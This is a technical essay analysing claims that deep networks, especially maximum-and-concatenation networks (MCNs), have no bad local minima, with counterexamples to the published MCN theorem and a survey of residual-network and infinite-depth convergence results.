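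3. By Theorem 1, every local minimum with l + 1 layers is at least as good as the best network with l layers, so its loss tends to zero too.

These steps do not need strong convexity. Step 3 uses only the non-strict inequality, which holds for any convex, differentiable loss, and step 2 uses only the continuity of the loss. Strict improvement at every layer is neither sufficient nor necessary for the loss to approach zero. The example with 0.1 + 1/l shows that it is not sufficient, and it is not necessary because the best loss could stay constant for many layers and then drop.

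The same reasoning would therefore cover cross-entropy, but the result would be vacuous. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is never zero at finite scores, so if the first step of the proof were valid, there would be no local minima, as with the logistic loss and a penalised exponential unit. A strongly convex loss at least has a finite best output for each example.

The corollary also assumes that the lowest possible loss is zero. Xie and colleagues say this loses no generality, which is true if we subtract each example's minimum loss from its loss. For a loss whose minimum is positive, such as cross-entropy plus a small multiple of ‖z‖², the corollary applies to the excess over that minimum.

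Injectivity is a bigger problem here than in Theorem 1. If there is one output and the readout is injective, the final state has a single entry, which must contain the exponential because the proof depends on it. If σ is a ReLU, that entry is a positive number plus a maximum that is never negative. If the readout is also the identity, the square loss on a target of −1 cannot fall below 1 at any depth. The corollary also relies on deep MCNs being able to fit the data, and this is false for some networks that satisfy every condition in Theorem 1.

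### What MCNs can approximate

Theorem 2, the approximation theorem, covers functions on the cube where every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A whole number β measures the function's smoothness. All the function's mixed derivatives of order up to 2β + 2 in each coordinate must be square-integrable, and its derivatives of orders 1, 3, …, 2β − 1 perpendicular to each face of the cube must vanish on that face. For β = 1, the second condition means that the function has zero slope perpendicular to each face at that face.

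With d input coordinates, the theorem bounds the largest error on the cube by a constant times

d · 2ᵈ · p² · 2^(−wl) + N^(−2β−2) · (ln N)^(d−1).

The numbers w, l, p and N set the size of the network. The first version of the theorem uses a width of order N_d·d·w·p·ln p and a depth of order l·ln p + N², where N_d = N(ln N)^(d−2). The second uses a width of order d·w·p·ln p, which does not depend on N, and a depth of order N_d(l·ln p + N²).

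The construction builds up complicated functions from maxima:

1. It approximates x² on the interval from 0 to 1 by subtracting zigzag functions from x. The k-th zigzag has 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth of height 4⁻ᵏ. After m of them, the result is the piecewise linear curve that agrees with x² at all multiples of 2⁻ᵐ, and its error is at most 4^(−m−1). Five zigzags already give an error below 0.00025.
2. Squares give products, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and products give polynomials.
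3. Polynomials of degree p approximate sines and cosines through their Taylor series. Higher frequencies come from cutting the interval into pieces and reusing the same wave, which takes up to about N² layers.
4. Products of these waves, one for each coordinate, form a Fourier basis. A weighted sum of basis functions approximates the target function, with N setting the number of terms.

The first term of the error formula is the error in computing the waves, and the second is the error from stopping the Fourier series after finitely many terms.

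Several details of the construction do not match the networks in Theorem 1. It uses a step function for σ, which jumps from 0 to 1, to locate the piece of the interval containing an input. It also omits the exponential from the direct input branch, which it sets to zero in some layers and to x in another. An exponential branch cannot be zero, but it can be constant, and later layers can subtract the constant, so this mismatch looks repairable. The count of Fourier terms is also too low when d is fixed. The paper drops a term of order N(ln N)^(d−1) because its coefficient shrinks as d grows, but for fixed d that term is the larger one once N is large.

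The width is a more serious issue for the corollary. The error in the appendix includes another term, of order eᵖ/pᵖ, from cutting off the Taylor series at degree p. For p = 10 this term is about 0.000002, and the paper absorbs it into the other term, but it does not shrink as the network gets deeper. Making the total error arbitrarily small requires increasing p, which also increases the width, even in the second version. The conclusion in the appendix is accordingly that the loss tends to zero as an MCN gets "deeper and wider", but the corollary mentions only depth.

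A much simpler network of fixed width can fit a finite training set. Suppose the inputs have one coordinate, ordered x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and there is one output. Each state then has three entries. Two belong to the linear part and hold the input x and a running sum s. The third is the nonlinear part. Its exponential is held constant, and its maximum computes max(x − xₖ, 0), plus a constant, for one interior training input xₖ. The next layer adds a multiple of this entry to s, subtracts the constant, and computes the same function for the next interior input. The running sum starts as a straight line and gains one kink per layer, so after n − 1 layers it can be the piecewise linear curve through all the data. If the inputs have several coordinates, the first layer can project them onto a direction along which they all differ.

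For the three examples with targets 1, 0 and 1, this takes two layers. The first computes x, −x and 1 + max(x, 0), and the second forms the sum −x + 2·max(x, 0) = |x|. The readout returns the running sum. It may also include the third entry, because the last layer can hold that entry constant and adjust the sum to compensate.

Such a network has zero loss at finite weights, and further layers can copy the running sum unchanged. Combined with Theorem 1, this would give a much stronger corollary, that every local minimum of these networks with at least n layers has exactly zero loss. One D would then work for every ε. The readout here is not injective, so the theorem applies only in the surjective reading. The strict inequality cannot hold because no loss is below zero, although two networks can fit the data perfectly with different hidden states.

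The approximation theorem would give a far larger depth. A colour image with 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers. With β = 1, the second term of the error formula is N⁻⁴(ln N)³⁰⁷¹, which stays above 1 for all N from 3 to about 10^2,940. The required depth includes N², so it is meaningless as a practical estimate. Smoother functions allow a smaller N, but the hidden constants are larger. The formula is an upper bound for approximating a function everywhere on the cube, whereas fitting a training set only requires the right values at n points. Even for that task, the simple construction needs 49,999 layers for 50,000 examples.

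### Local minima and weights that grow

All these statements concern local minima at finite weights. The introduction of the MCN paper says that the skip connection moves bad local minima to infinity, and suggests that training may still tend towards the good ones that remain. A later remark says divergence is not a problem, because the results hold without any weight approaching zero or infinity. But, as with the penalised exponential unit, a theorem about local minima does not apply to a training run whose weights never settle.

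An MCN can have such runs because its exponential branch never reaches zero. Take one layer with a single entry exp(b) + max(·, ·), where σ is a ReLU and the maximum is zero on all the data. Suppose all targets are 0, so the square loss is e^(2b). Gradient descent with very small steps, started at b = 0, gives a loss of 1/(1 + 4t) after training time t, while b decreases without bound. The divergence does no harm here because the loss still tends to zero. But this network has no local minimum, so Theorem 1 holds for it only vacuously. Xie and colleagues say that for general regression problems a penalty on the weights may not prevent divergence, and they leave analysis of the training algorithm to future work.

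### Appending MCN layers to an existing network

The paper also proposes adding MCN layers to other architectures, which would give them the same guarantee. One version also trains the original network, and the other keeps it fixed.

In the first version, Corollary 4.2, the original network is frozen and its output h₀(x) becomes the input of an MCN, so training adjusts only the MCN's weights. If h₀ is injective, meaning it gives different inputs different features, and the other conditions hold, then every local minimum of a deep enough MCN has a loss of at most ε. This follows directly from applying Corollary 4.1 to the features h₀(xᵢ) instead of the raw inputs.

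h₀ must be injective, but only on the training inputs. In the problem with inputs −1, 0 and 1, for example, h₀(x) = max(x, 0) maps −1 and 0 to the same feature. Their targets differ, so the average loss is at least 1/6 however many MCN layers follow.

The second version, Theorem 5, trains all the weights together. It assumes only that some setting of the original network's weights makes h₀ injective. The proof compares a local minimum of the whole network, with l + 1 MCN layers, to two other quantities:

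- The first is the lowest loss that the whole network can reach with l MCN layers. According to the paper, Theorem 1 shows that the local minimum is at least as good as this.
- The second is the lowest loss with l MCN layers when the original network is fixed at an injective setting. This is no lower than the first quantity, because fixing some weights can only raise the minimum, and by the interpolation argument above it tends to zero as l grows.

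The gap is in the first comparison. Theorem 1 requires the MCN's inputs to be distinct, but here those inputs are the features at the local minimum, not at the injective setting. The assumptions allow the original network to map all training inputs to the same point at that minimum.

Such a case is easy to construct. Let the original network be h₀(x) = max(ux + v, 0), again with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. At u = 1 and v = 2, the features are 1, 2 and 3, so an injective setting exists. At u = 0 and v = −1, all three features are 0 and remain 0 under small changes to u and v. The MCN layers then receive the same input for every example, so their output is constant. If their weights make that output 2/3, the loss is 2/9, the lowest any constant can reach. No small change to the weights lowers the loss, so this is a local minimum at every depth. The theorem therefore fails as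 stated even if Theorem 1 is correct.

One could close this gap by connecting the exponential units to the raw inputs x, which are always distinct, instead of to h₀(x), but the result would still rest on Theorem 1. The frozen version does not have this gap because its features never change.

### The projection formula for the square loss

The appendix of the MCN paper has another result about depth, Theorem 9, which does not use the exponential units at all. It assumes the square loss and a trained linear readout. At a local minimum, it states, the training loss is

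L(θ) = (1/n) ‖y − P y‖²,

where y is the vector of all targets and P is the projection onto the span of the columns of a matrix D. Those columns are the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights in L, W and the readout. This is the formula that Kawaguchi and colleagues derived for ordinary ReLU networks, and the proof is the same.

The proof assumes that the loss is differentiable at the local minimum, although the theorem's statement omits this assumption. The maximum in each layer has a kink wherever its two arguments are equal, so the assumption excludes some minima.

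The second part of the theorem uses the linear branch. Suppose that W does not act on the linear part of the previous state (and that the A matrices act only on the input, as they do in the proof). The linear parts then form a chain of matrices that runs through the whole network and never feeds into the maxima. Changing a matrix in this chain does not affect the nonlinear parts, so the method from deep linear networks applies and shows that the errors are perpendicular to the input of each layer in the chain.

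The errors are thus perpendicular to every hidden state, and the loss at the local minimum is no higher than that of a linear regression of the targets on all the hidden states together. Kawaguchi and colleagues have a similar theorem for ordinary networks, but it requires some units to act linearly on the training data at the minimum. They point out that a suitable architecture can guarantee this, and the linear branch of an MCN does. That branch has to be at least as wide as the output, because otherwise the chain of matrices is a bottleneck. The published proof tacitly assumes this when it treats the product of the matrices as square.

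The same reasoning covers the raw input, since the first linear part acts directly on it. Every local minimum of such an MCN is therefore at least as good as ordinary linear regression. This also holds at the kinks, because the output is a smooth function of the weights in the linear chain. Residual networks have the same kind of guarantee. Unlike the near-zero claim, this result does not depend on the disputed step in the proof of Theorem 1.

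Xie and colleagues also argue from the formula that the span of the columns expands as an MCN gets deeper and wider, so that the loss falls, which they summarise as "it is the deeper the better". But, as in ordinary networks, the added columns need not point in new directions. If, for instance, every exponential is constant on the data and every maximum always selects its first argument, all hidden states are straight-line functions of the input. In the example with three points, all the columns are then combinations of the constant vector (1, 1, 1) and the input vector (−1, 0, 1). The formula gives a loss of 2/9 at any such point of zero gradient, however many layers the network has.

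## A counterexample to the MCN theorem at every depth

An MCN with one unit per layer contradicts the theorem of Xie and colleagues. On four training examples, this network has a local minimum with a loss of about 10.2 at every depth from two layers up, although a single layer can reach a loss of zero. The example meets all the conditions of the theorem and of the near-zero corollary, and readers can check it with a pocket calculator.

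### One unit per layer

Each state is a single number, so there is room only for the nonlinear part. Let σ be a ReLU that acts on the raw input x, and leave out constants, as the published proof does. Each layer then computes

xₖ₊₁ = exp(bx) + max(w·xₖ, max(ax, 0)),

with its own weights a, b and w. The readout is the identity, which is both injective and surjective, so the example does not depend on which of the two conditions the theorem really needs. The loss is the square loss. The inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the targets are 1 + 10|x|, that is 21, 11, 11 and 21.

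One layer fits these data exactly. With b = 0, w = −10 and a = 10, it computes 1 + max(−10x, max(10x, 0)) = 1 + 10|x|.

Now take a network with two or more layers and set w = −1 in the last one. The state that enters the last layer is an exponential plus a maximum that is never negative, so it is positive on every example, whatever the earlier weights are. Multiplied by −1 it is negative, and the maximum always selects the ReLU instead. The network's output is therefore

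exp(bx) + max(ax, 0),

where a and b belong to the last layer. The earlier layers have no effect on it.

This function cannot fit the data. If a is positive, the ReLU is zero at the two negative inputs, and the exponential has to produce 11 at x = −1 and 21 at x = −2. Writing r for exp(−b), its values there are r and r², and no r comes close to both targets. At the two positive inputs, the best choice of a for a given r leaves a squared error of (1 − 1/r)⁴/5. The total squared error is then

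(r − 11)² + (r² − 21)² + (1 − 1/r)⁴/5,

which is smallest at r ≈ 4.656, or b ≈ −1.538, with a ≈ 10.54. Negative values of a give the mirror image of this solution.

| Input | Target | Exponential | ReLU | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 21 | 21.680 | 0 | 21.680 | 0.680 |
| −1 | 11 | 4.656 | 0 | 4.656 | −6.344 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.215 | 10.539 | 10.753 | −0.247 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.046 | 21.077 | 21.123 | 0.123 |

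The squared errors add up to 40.78, so the training loss is about 10.2.

This point is a local minimum of the whole network's loss. Small changes to w and to the earlier weights leave w·xₖ negative on all four examples, so they do not change the output. Small changes to a and b cannot lower the loss, because their values are already optimal. The same argument works for any network with two or more layers.

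The deeper networks can also fit the data exactly. Let the second-to-last layer compute 2⁻ˣ, with its a and w set to zero, and let the last layer compute 1 + max(5·2⁻ˣ, max(10x, 0)). At the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the maximum is 20, 10, 10 and 20, as required, so the global minimum of the loss is zero at every depth. Theorem 1 would bound every local minimum of the network with l + 1 layers by the best loss with l layers, which is zero, but that network has a local minimum with loss 10.2. The near-zero corollary fails for every ε below 10.2, because no depth D removes this minimum. The version that appends an MCN to a frozen network also fails, because the frozen network may pass on its input.

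Whenever the last w is negative, the gradient with respect to that w and all earlier weights is zero, so gradient descent changes only a and b and can never bring the loss below 10.2. If the initial w comes from a distribution symmetric around zero, half of all training runs fail this way, at any depth.

The example doesn't depend on a coincidence in the data either. The loss curves upwards in a and b at the minimum, so a small change to the inputs or targets moves the minimum only slightly. Halving the inputs puts them in the cube that the approximation theorem covers, and requires only doubling the weights that act on them. *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) gives concrete data sets on which ordinary networks have very poor local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) uses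 a similar strategy to the one here for ordinary networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids. Its proof finds a strict local minimum of a network with a single sigmoid and uses it to show that a bad local minimum of a wider network survives any small enough change to the data.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The first step of the published proof is the claim that, at a local minimum, the sums Σᵢ gᵢcᵢxᵢᵗ are zero for every power t ≥ 1. Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is twice the error, and cᵢ is the value of the exponential. The table gives both. For t = 1 the terms cancel because the sum is the derivative of the loss with respect to b, which is zero at a local minimum. For t = 2 the sum is about 59.

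To see why a local minimum allows this, change b by a small amount δ. Up to second order, the total squared error changes by

δ·Σᵢ gᵢcᵢxᵢ + δ²·(½Σᵢ gᵢcᵢxᵢ² + Σᵢ cᵢ²xᵢ²).

The first sum is zero. In the bracket, the first term is about 29 and the second about 1,900. The second term comes from the curvature of the square loss. The published proof puts it into a remainder of order δ², which it drops as negligible compared with the series it keeps. But the t = 2 term of that series is also of order δ², and here it is about 65 times smaller than the dropped term. A local minimum requires only that the bracket not be negative, so the sum for t = 2 can take any positive value, and even moderately negative ones. Strong convexity, which the corollary assumes, makes this problem worse, because it guarantees that the dropped term is positive.

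The proof would contain another mistake even if the remainder were negligible. It starts from an inequality that holds for all small changes and concludes that every term is zero. Reversing the sign of δ reverses the sign of its odd powers, so the sum for t = 1 must be zero. But δ² does not change, so for t = 2 the argument would still give only an inequality.

The proof by Liang and colleagues for a penalised exponential unit avoids both problems. Because the unit's amplitude is zero at a local minimum, they can change it by as little as e^(−1/ε) while changing the input weights by ε, which makes the curvature term negligible compared with every power in the series. They can also change the amplitude in either direction, which turns each inequality into an equation. In an MCN layer the exponential has a fixed amplitude of 1, so neither step is possible.

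### Linear parts, constants and other readouts

The counterexample might seem to depend on the network's narrowness, missing constants or fixed readout. A linear part is easy to add if the readout remains the identity. The network then has one linear output and one nonlinear output. If the linear output has a target of 0 on every example and its incoming weights are zero, its loss is zero and cannot fall, while the nonlinear output is stuck as before.

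The case closest to practice has a single output that combines the linear and nonlinear entries. Here a different construction works, for layers of any width, with constants in all the maps and with any continuous σ. In every layer, choose the constant that goes with W so large that the maximum selects the W branch on all examples, with a clear margin. Each layer then only forms linear combinations of the previous state and adds exponentials of the input. If the input has one coordinate, the network computes

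f(x) = α + βx + Σₖ Aₖ exp(bₖx),

with one term for each exponential in the network. The numbers α, β, Aₖ and bₖ vary continuously with the weights.

Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 2 and 1. Choose weights for which every bₖ is zero, every Aₖ is positive and the output is the constant 4/3. Positive entries in the W and L matrices of the later layers and in the readout make the Aₖ positive. The loss is 2/9. After any small change to the weights, the Aₖ are still positive, so f is a straight line plus a sum of convex functions, and is itself convex. Hence f(−1) + f(1) − 2f(0) is at least 0. For the targets, the same expression is −2. The errors e(x) = f(x) − y therefore satisfy

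e(−1) + e(1) − 2e(0) ≥ 2,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least 2²/6 = 2/3. The average is at least 2/9, so the point is a local minimum.

Two layers can fit these data exactly. The first computes x in a linear entry and v = 1 + max(x, 0) in a nonlinear one, and the second computes 4 + x − 2v, which equals 2 − |x|. Further layers can copy the result. Theorem 1 therefore also fails for this kind of network with three or more layers, and the loss of 2/9 persists at every depth and width. This holds whether the readout is trained or fixed with positive coefficients on the nonlinear entries.

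The counterexample works for any number of distinct inputs with one coordinate and almost all targets. Let rᵢ be the output of the best straight line minus the target, and let M be the sum of the rᵢxᵢ². If M is positive, expanding the loss to second order shows that the straight-line fit with positive Aₖ is a local minimum at every depth. If M is negative, as it is for the data in earlier sections with targets 1, 0 and 1, the fit with negative Aₖ is a local minimum at every depth, provided that the readout is trained and can take the required sign. The only exceptions are targets for which M is exactly zero.

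The same device gives MCNs bad local minima under the logistic loss, which Theorem 1 also covers because it only requires the loss to be convex. One example has inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels −1, +1 and −1. Among convex functions, the constant −ln 2 has the lowest logistic loss on these labels, about 0.64, so the corresponding weights are a local minimum. At every depth, the network with these weights misclassifies the middle example, whereas a suitable two-layer network can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

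Some cases remain unsettled:

- If a fixed readout gives some exponentials in the last layer a positive coefficient and others a negative one, f is no longer convex or concave near the chosen point, and the argument breaks down. Other bad local minima may exist there.
- With d input coordinates, M becomes the d × d matrix Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The construction works if all its eigenvalues have the same sign, which is rare for arbitrary targets when d is large. For typical image data it therefore proves nothing, although no valid proof rules out bad local minima there either.
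- The image networks that Xie and colleagues trained use convolutions and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using the other examples in the batch. Neither construction covers them directly.

As of April 2024, the preprint by Xie and colleagues had only one version, from July 2020. The conference's page for the published paper shows no correction, and the copy on co-author Zhouchen Lin's website states the theorem in its original form.

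### What a repair would prove

The most direct repair is to give each exponential in the last layer a trainable amplitude d and add λd² to the loss. Each exponential then contributes d·exp(Ãx₀ + b̃). The argument of Liang and colleagues now applies, so if the readout is surjective on the nonlinear entries, each output at a local minimum is the best possible for its example. The exponentials in earlier layers can stay as they are.

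With the square loss and distinct inputs, every local minimum of the repaired network would have zero loss at any depth, which is stronger than the corollary. As before, a network that cannot fit the data without its last exponentials has no local minima. Depth therefore helps only by making an exact fit possible, and any other architecture that can fit the data would work equally well. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling proved the same result for arbitrary networks with one penalised exponential unit per output, so the repaired theorem would add little to theirs.

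The repair also brings back the paths to infinity that a penalised exponential unit creates. Training along such a path may reach a low loss, but the weights never converge, and the penalised units fit the data, not the rest of the MCN.

Liang and colleagues point out that making the amplitudes trainable is not enough without a penalty on them, since their earlier paper found data sets on which bad local minima remain even with an added exponential unit. The convex construction shows the same for MCNs. The later layers and the readout multiply the exponentials by trainable coefficients, and the Aₖ are the combined effect of these coefficients. The bad local minima occur where the Aₖ are positive. One can lower a single Aₖ to zero and raise α to compensate, without changing the loss. At Aₖ = 0 the point is no longer a local minimum, because the argument with powers now works, and a slightly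 negative Aₖ lets the network bend downwards and fit the data better. Gradient descent does not follow this path, however, because the path starts along a flat stretch where the gradient is zero. The penalty removes the bad minima by ruling out every point where the amplitude is not zero.

A weaker version of the theorem keeps the architecture and claims only the comparison with linear regression from the previous section, whose proof does not use the faulty step. That guarantee cannot improve with depth, because the local minimum in the convex construction has exactly the loss of linear regression at every depth.

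## Networks of unbounded depth as differential equations

In an MCN, each new layer can change its input as much as earlier layers change theirs. Another line of work shrinks each layer's change as the number of layers grows. It uses residual networks with L blocks and multiplies each block's correction by 1/L. As L increases, the network approaches the solution of a differential equation in which depth plays the role of time. In this section, L is the number of blocks and E is the training loss.

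Proofs of this kind have to show that a nonzero gradient of the loss at the output stays nonzero when propagated back to the blocks, and that changing some block's weights can then reduce the loss. The first condition holds at any depth because each block makes only a small correction to its input. The theorems below differ mainly in how they ensure the second.

### Linear blocks close to the identity

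Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, studied residual networks without activations, which compute

(I + A_L)⋯(I + A₂)(I + A₁)x,

where I is the identity matrix and the A's are square matrices of weights. The loss is the square loss, and the targets are Rx plus noise for some matrix R. Let D be the difference between the network's product and R, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ. The gradient in Aᵢ is then

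2 · (product of the factors above i)ᵀ · DΣ · (product of the factors below i)ᵀ.

Suppose that no Aᵢ multiplies the length of any vector by more than τ, where τ < 1. Then Aᵢh is shorter than h for every nonzero h, so h + Aᵢh cannot be zero and every factor I + Aᵢ is invertible. The gradient is therefore zero only if DΣ = 0, and if the inputs span the whole space, then D = 0. Every critical point in this region is a global minimum, so the region contains no bad local minima or saddle points. An ordinary linear network with two or more layers has a bad critical point where all weights are zero. In the residual version, the corresponding point is Aᵢ = −I, which lies outside the region.

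The theorem has a quantitative form. The squared length of the gradient is at least

4L · (1 − τ)^(2L−2) · σ · (E − E_min),

where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and E_min is the lowest reachable loss. For a fixed τ this bound collapses with depth, since τ = 0.1 and L = 100 already give a factor (1 − τ)^(2L−2) of about 10⁻⁹. If τ is c/L, however, the factor never falls below about e^(−2c), so the bound does not weaken with depth. Hardt and Ma show that for large L, some global minimum has all its Aᵢ no larger than (4π + 3γ)/L, where γ measures how strongly R stretches or shrinks vectors. Even with γ = 0, this gives c ≈ 12.6 and a factor of about 10⁻¹¹. They did not try to optimise the constants.

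The small global minimum exists only if R has a positive determinant, because a product of matrices close to the identity always has a positive determinant. In one dimension with R = −1, the region contains no critical points, so the theorem is vacuous. Hardt and Ma avoid this by adding a coordinate to the inputs and the negative of that coordinate to the targets.

The theorem covers all critical points in its region, but gradient descent may leave that region. The loss at these points equals the loss of the best linear fit, as it does for the linear networks discussed earlier.

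### Nonlinear layers that can change freely

For nonlinear networks, Hardt and Ma prove that a ReLU residual network with about n·log n + r² weights can exactly fit any assignment of r class labels to n training inputs, provided the inputs have length 1 and lie at least some fixed distance apart. The network's width is of order log n and its depth of order n/log n. The proof constructs the weights by hand and does not show that training finds them. According to Shamir, Hardt and Ma named the absence of bad local minima in nonlinear residual networks as a major open problem.

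According to *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), Bartlett, Evans and Long (2018) considered compositions of functions close to the identity and measured the slope of the loss with respect to the functions themselves, not the weights. If the correction each layer adds to its input changes by less than the input does, each layer is one-to-one and its derivative is invertible. Different training inputs then reach any given layer as different states. If that layer can become any function, a small change to it can push each example's state in its own direction, and the later layers pass these pushes on to the output. So whenever the loss has a nonzero slope at some example's output, a change to the layer lowers the loss.

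A layer with weights cannot change so freely. If every block computes h + V·tanh(Uh) and all the matrices U and V are zero, the network is exactly the identity. The gradient in V is zero because tanh(Uh) is zero, and the gradient in U is zero because V is zero, so the point is critical whatever the targets are. In one dimension with input 1 and target 2, it is a saddle point, since the loss falls if U and V have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. Lu and colleagues report that Bartlett, Evans and Long warned that their conclusion may fail for realistic ResNets.

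### Depth as time

With the factor 1/L, block ℓ of a residual network computes

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + (1/L) φ(x_ℓ, θ_ℓ),

where φ is the correction and θ_ℓ the block's weights. This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation, which follows a curve by taking many short straight steps. If the weights vary smoothly from block to block, the network approaches the solution at time 1 of

dx/dt = φ(x(t), θ(t)), x(0) = input.

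For example, if every block multiplies its input by 1 + w/L, a network of L blocks multiplies its input by (1 + w/L)^L, which tends to eʷ as L grows. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) gives conditions under which the difference between the network and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

With this scaling, if the derivative of φ in the state never exceeds K in size and L is greater than K, the network multiplies the size of any small change in its input by a factor between (1 − K/L)^L and (1 + K/L)^L. For K = 1 and 50 blocks, these bounds are about 0.36 and 2.69, and they tend to 1/e and e as the depth grows. The gradient with respect to the state therefore has a comparable size at the output and at the first block, whatever the depth. Peyré points out that this does not control the gradients with respect to the weights or make every loss easy to minimise.

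The limit also restricts what a network can compute. Two solutions of the differential equation that start at different points never meet. If the state is a single number, the solutions keep their order, so a larger input always gives a larger output. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, such a network can bring its average squared error arbitrarily close to 1/6 by moving its outputs toward ½, ½ and 1. It can't reach 1/6, because the first two outputs would have to be equal. Adding a second coordinate that starts at 0 and serves as the output removes this obstacle. The first coordinate can stay at x while the second grows at the constant rate |x|, which gives outputs of exactly 1, 0 and 1.

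### Local minima over distributions of blocks

Lu and colleagues describe an infinitely deep network by a distribution ρ(θ, t), which gives the share of blocks near depth t that have weights θ. The state follows

dX/dt = ∫ f(X, θ) ρ(θ, t) dθ,

where f is the correction of a single block. A fixed linear map turns the input into the starting state, another fixed linear map reads out the result, and training changes only ρ. The loss is the square loss. The paper's theorem is that wherever E is positive, some change of ρ lowers it, so every local minimum over distributions has zero loss and is global.

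The analysis starts by comparing the deep network with a shallow one. When a network of L blocks is expanded in powers of 1/L, at most Lᵏ/k! terms pass through k blocks, and each carries a factor of 1/Lᵏ. Terms that pass through many blocks therefore contribute little, and the network resembles a sum of blocks applied directly to the input, which is a very wide network with one hidden layer.

The proof follows the free-layer argument above. Let p(x, t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at depth t. It obeys a linear differential equation, so if it is nonzero at the output, it is nonzero at every depth. Different inputs have different states, so some function of the state equals −p on every example. If mixtures of blocks can approximate any function, then replacing a small share of the blocks near depth t with suitable others adds a small multiple of this function and lowers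 the loss. The infinite supply of blocks makes this possible, since a single block cannot approximate every function. The estimates depend on the size of the weights but not on depth.

Besides bounded data and smooth variation of ρ with depth, the theorem assumes that weighted sums of the functions σ(θ·x) can approximate any function. This is not quite enough, because weighted sums may have negative coefficients, while the shares in a distribution cannot be negative and the paper's blocks, σ(θx), have no trained weight after the activation. If σ is a ReLU, every block can only increase the entries of the state. Suppose the readout averages the entries, and every target is 1 below the average of the starting state. The error is then at least 1 on every example, and the loss, which has a factor ½ in the paper, is at least ½. Setting all weights to zero reaches this value, so the point is a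 global minimum with positive loss, although the theorem implies that a direction of descent exists there. Giving each block a trained output weight of either sign fixes the problem, and the later papers discussed below allow for this.

Even with this repair, a network may be unable to reach zero loss. The network whose state is a single number always has a loss above 1/6 on the three examples, so it has no local minima, and the theorem holds vacuously.

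The theorem is about a different notion of local minimum from the one for finite networks. Consider blocks on a one-number state that compute

x + (1/L) · v · max(ux + b, 0),

each with its own v, u and b, and set u = 0 and b = −1 in all of them. Every ReLU is off and, as in earlier examples, stays off under small changes to the weights. The network outputs x, with a loss of 4/3 on the three examples, and this is a local minimum at every depth L. It is a bad one, because blocks with b = 1 could shift all outputs upwards by 2/3 and lower the loss to 8/9. In terms of distributions it is not a local minimum at all. If a share m of the blocks switches to v = 1 and b = 1, the loss changes by −4m/3 + m², which is negative for small m.

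The two descriptions use different measures of distance. If we measure a change to the network by the root mean square of the changes to its blocks, moving one of L blocks by a distance of 1 counts as a change of only 1/√L. By that measure, the region around the bad minimum where no point has lower loss shrinks as the network gets deeper and vanishes in the limit. But gradient descent moves every block continuously along its own gradient, and all the gradients are zero at the bad minimum, so it stays there at any depth.

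For this reason Lu and colleagues add a theorem about gradient flow. It assumes that a block's output scales as a power of the size of its weights. If the flow converges to a distribution that contains blocks with weights in every direction at every depth, the loss is zero. The switched-off network lacks this spread of weights because all its blocks are alike. The theorem does not establish that the flow converges or that the distribution stays spread out.

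Their flow also lets blocks move to other depths, which ordinary training does not do. Lu and colleagues turned this into a training method that learns a position for each block and sorts the blocks by it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the test error of a 20-layer ResNet from 8.75% to 8.19%, and that of a 164-layer ResNet from 5.46% to 5.19%. They left the proof that finite networks follow the limiting flow to future work.

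### Where gradient flow goes

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Overparameterization of deep ResNet*, supplied such a proof for a closely related model in which blocks keep their depth. Their networks have L blocks with M units each, and they divide the sum of the units' outputs by ML. They add a penalty on the weights that fades away as training proceeds. Up to any chosen training time S, the loss of the finite network stays within ε of the loss in the limit, with probability at least 1 − η, provided that

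L > C/ε and M > C/(ε²η),

where C depends on the initial distribution and on S. Depth and width can grow independently of each other. The initial weights have to vary continuously with depth, so neighbouring blocks start out nearly the same.

Another theorem shows that if the flow converges to a distribution that, at some depth, has blocks with weights everywhere in the space, then the loss tends to zero. Combining the two theorems, Ding and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large ResNet trained for long enough has a loss below any ε with high probability. This result covers one training path from a random start, not all local minima. It also gives no explicit depth requirement, because a smaller ε requires a longer training time, C depends on that time, and the paper gives no formula for how quickly C grows.

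Ding and colleagues call the two assumptions about the limit "difficult to justify", and for many targets they cannot both hold. In their model the state starts as the input itself, and the readout g is a fixed smooth function whose slope is never zero. The differential equation transforms the input by a map with an invertible derivative, so the slope of the network's output with respect to the input is never zero either. The paper also assumes that the inputs have a bounded probability density. If they fill a region in which the target has a peak or a trough, as x² does on an interval around 0, the target's slope is zero at that point, and no network of this kind equals the target exactly. The loss at any limiting distribution is then positive, so by their theorem the flow does not converge to a distribution with weights everywhere. Padding the inputs with a constant coordinate would remove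 the obstacle, but padded inputs no longer have a density.

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2021), in *On global convergence of ResNets*, got a result about all critical points by simplifying the blocks. Each block computes Wφ(z), where φ is a fixed list of nonlinear features of the state z and training changes only W. The output is still highly nonlinear in the weights, because the blocks feed into one another. The paper proves that

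‖∇E‖² ≥ 2m · E,

where m is positive and depends only on the size of the weights. An inequality of this type, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, means that the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero.

The proof again shows that a nonzero slope at the output stays nonzero at every depth and produces a nonzero gradient in the weights. The gradient in W at depth t is the sum over examples of pᵢφ(zᵢ)ᵀ, where pᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the state zᵢ. As in the argument for very wide layers, if the feature vectors φ(zᵢ) are linearly independent, this sum is zero only if every pᵢ is zero, and then the slope at the output is zero too. The states zᵢ are always distinct in the infinite-depth limit, so sufficiently rich features are linearly independent on them. The result extends from the square loss to any smooth, strongly convex loss, the same class of losses as in the near-zero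 claim for MCNs.

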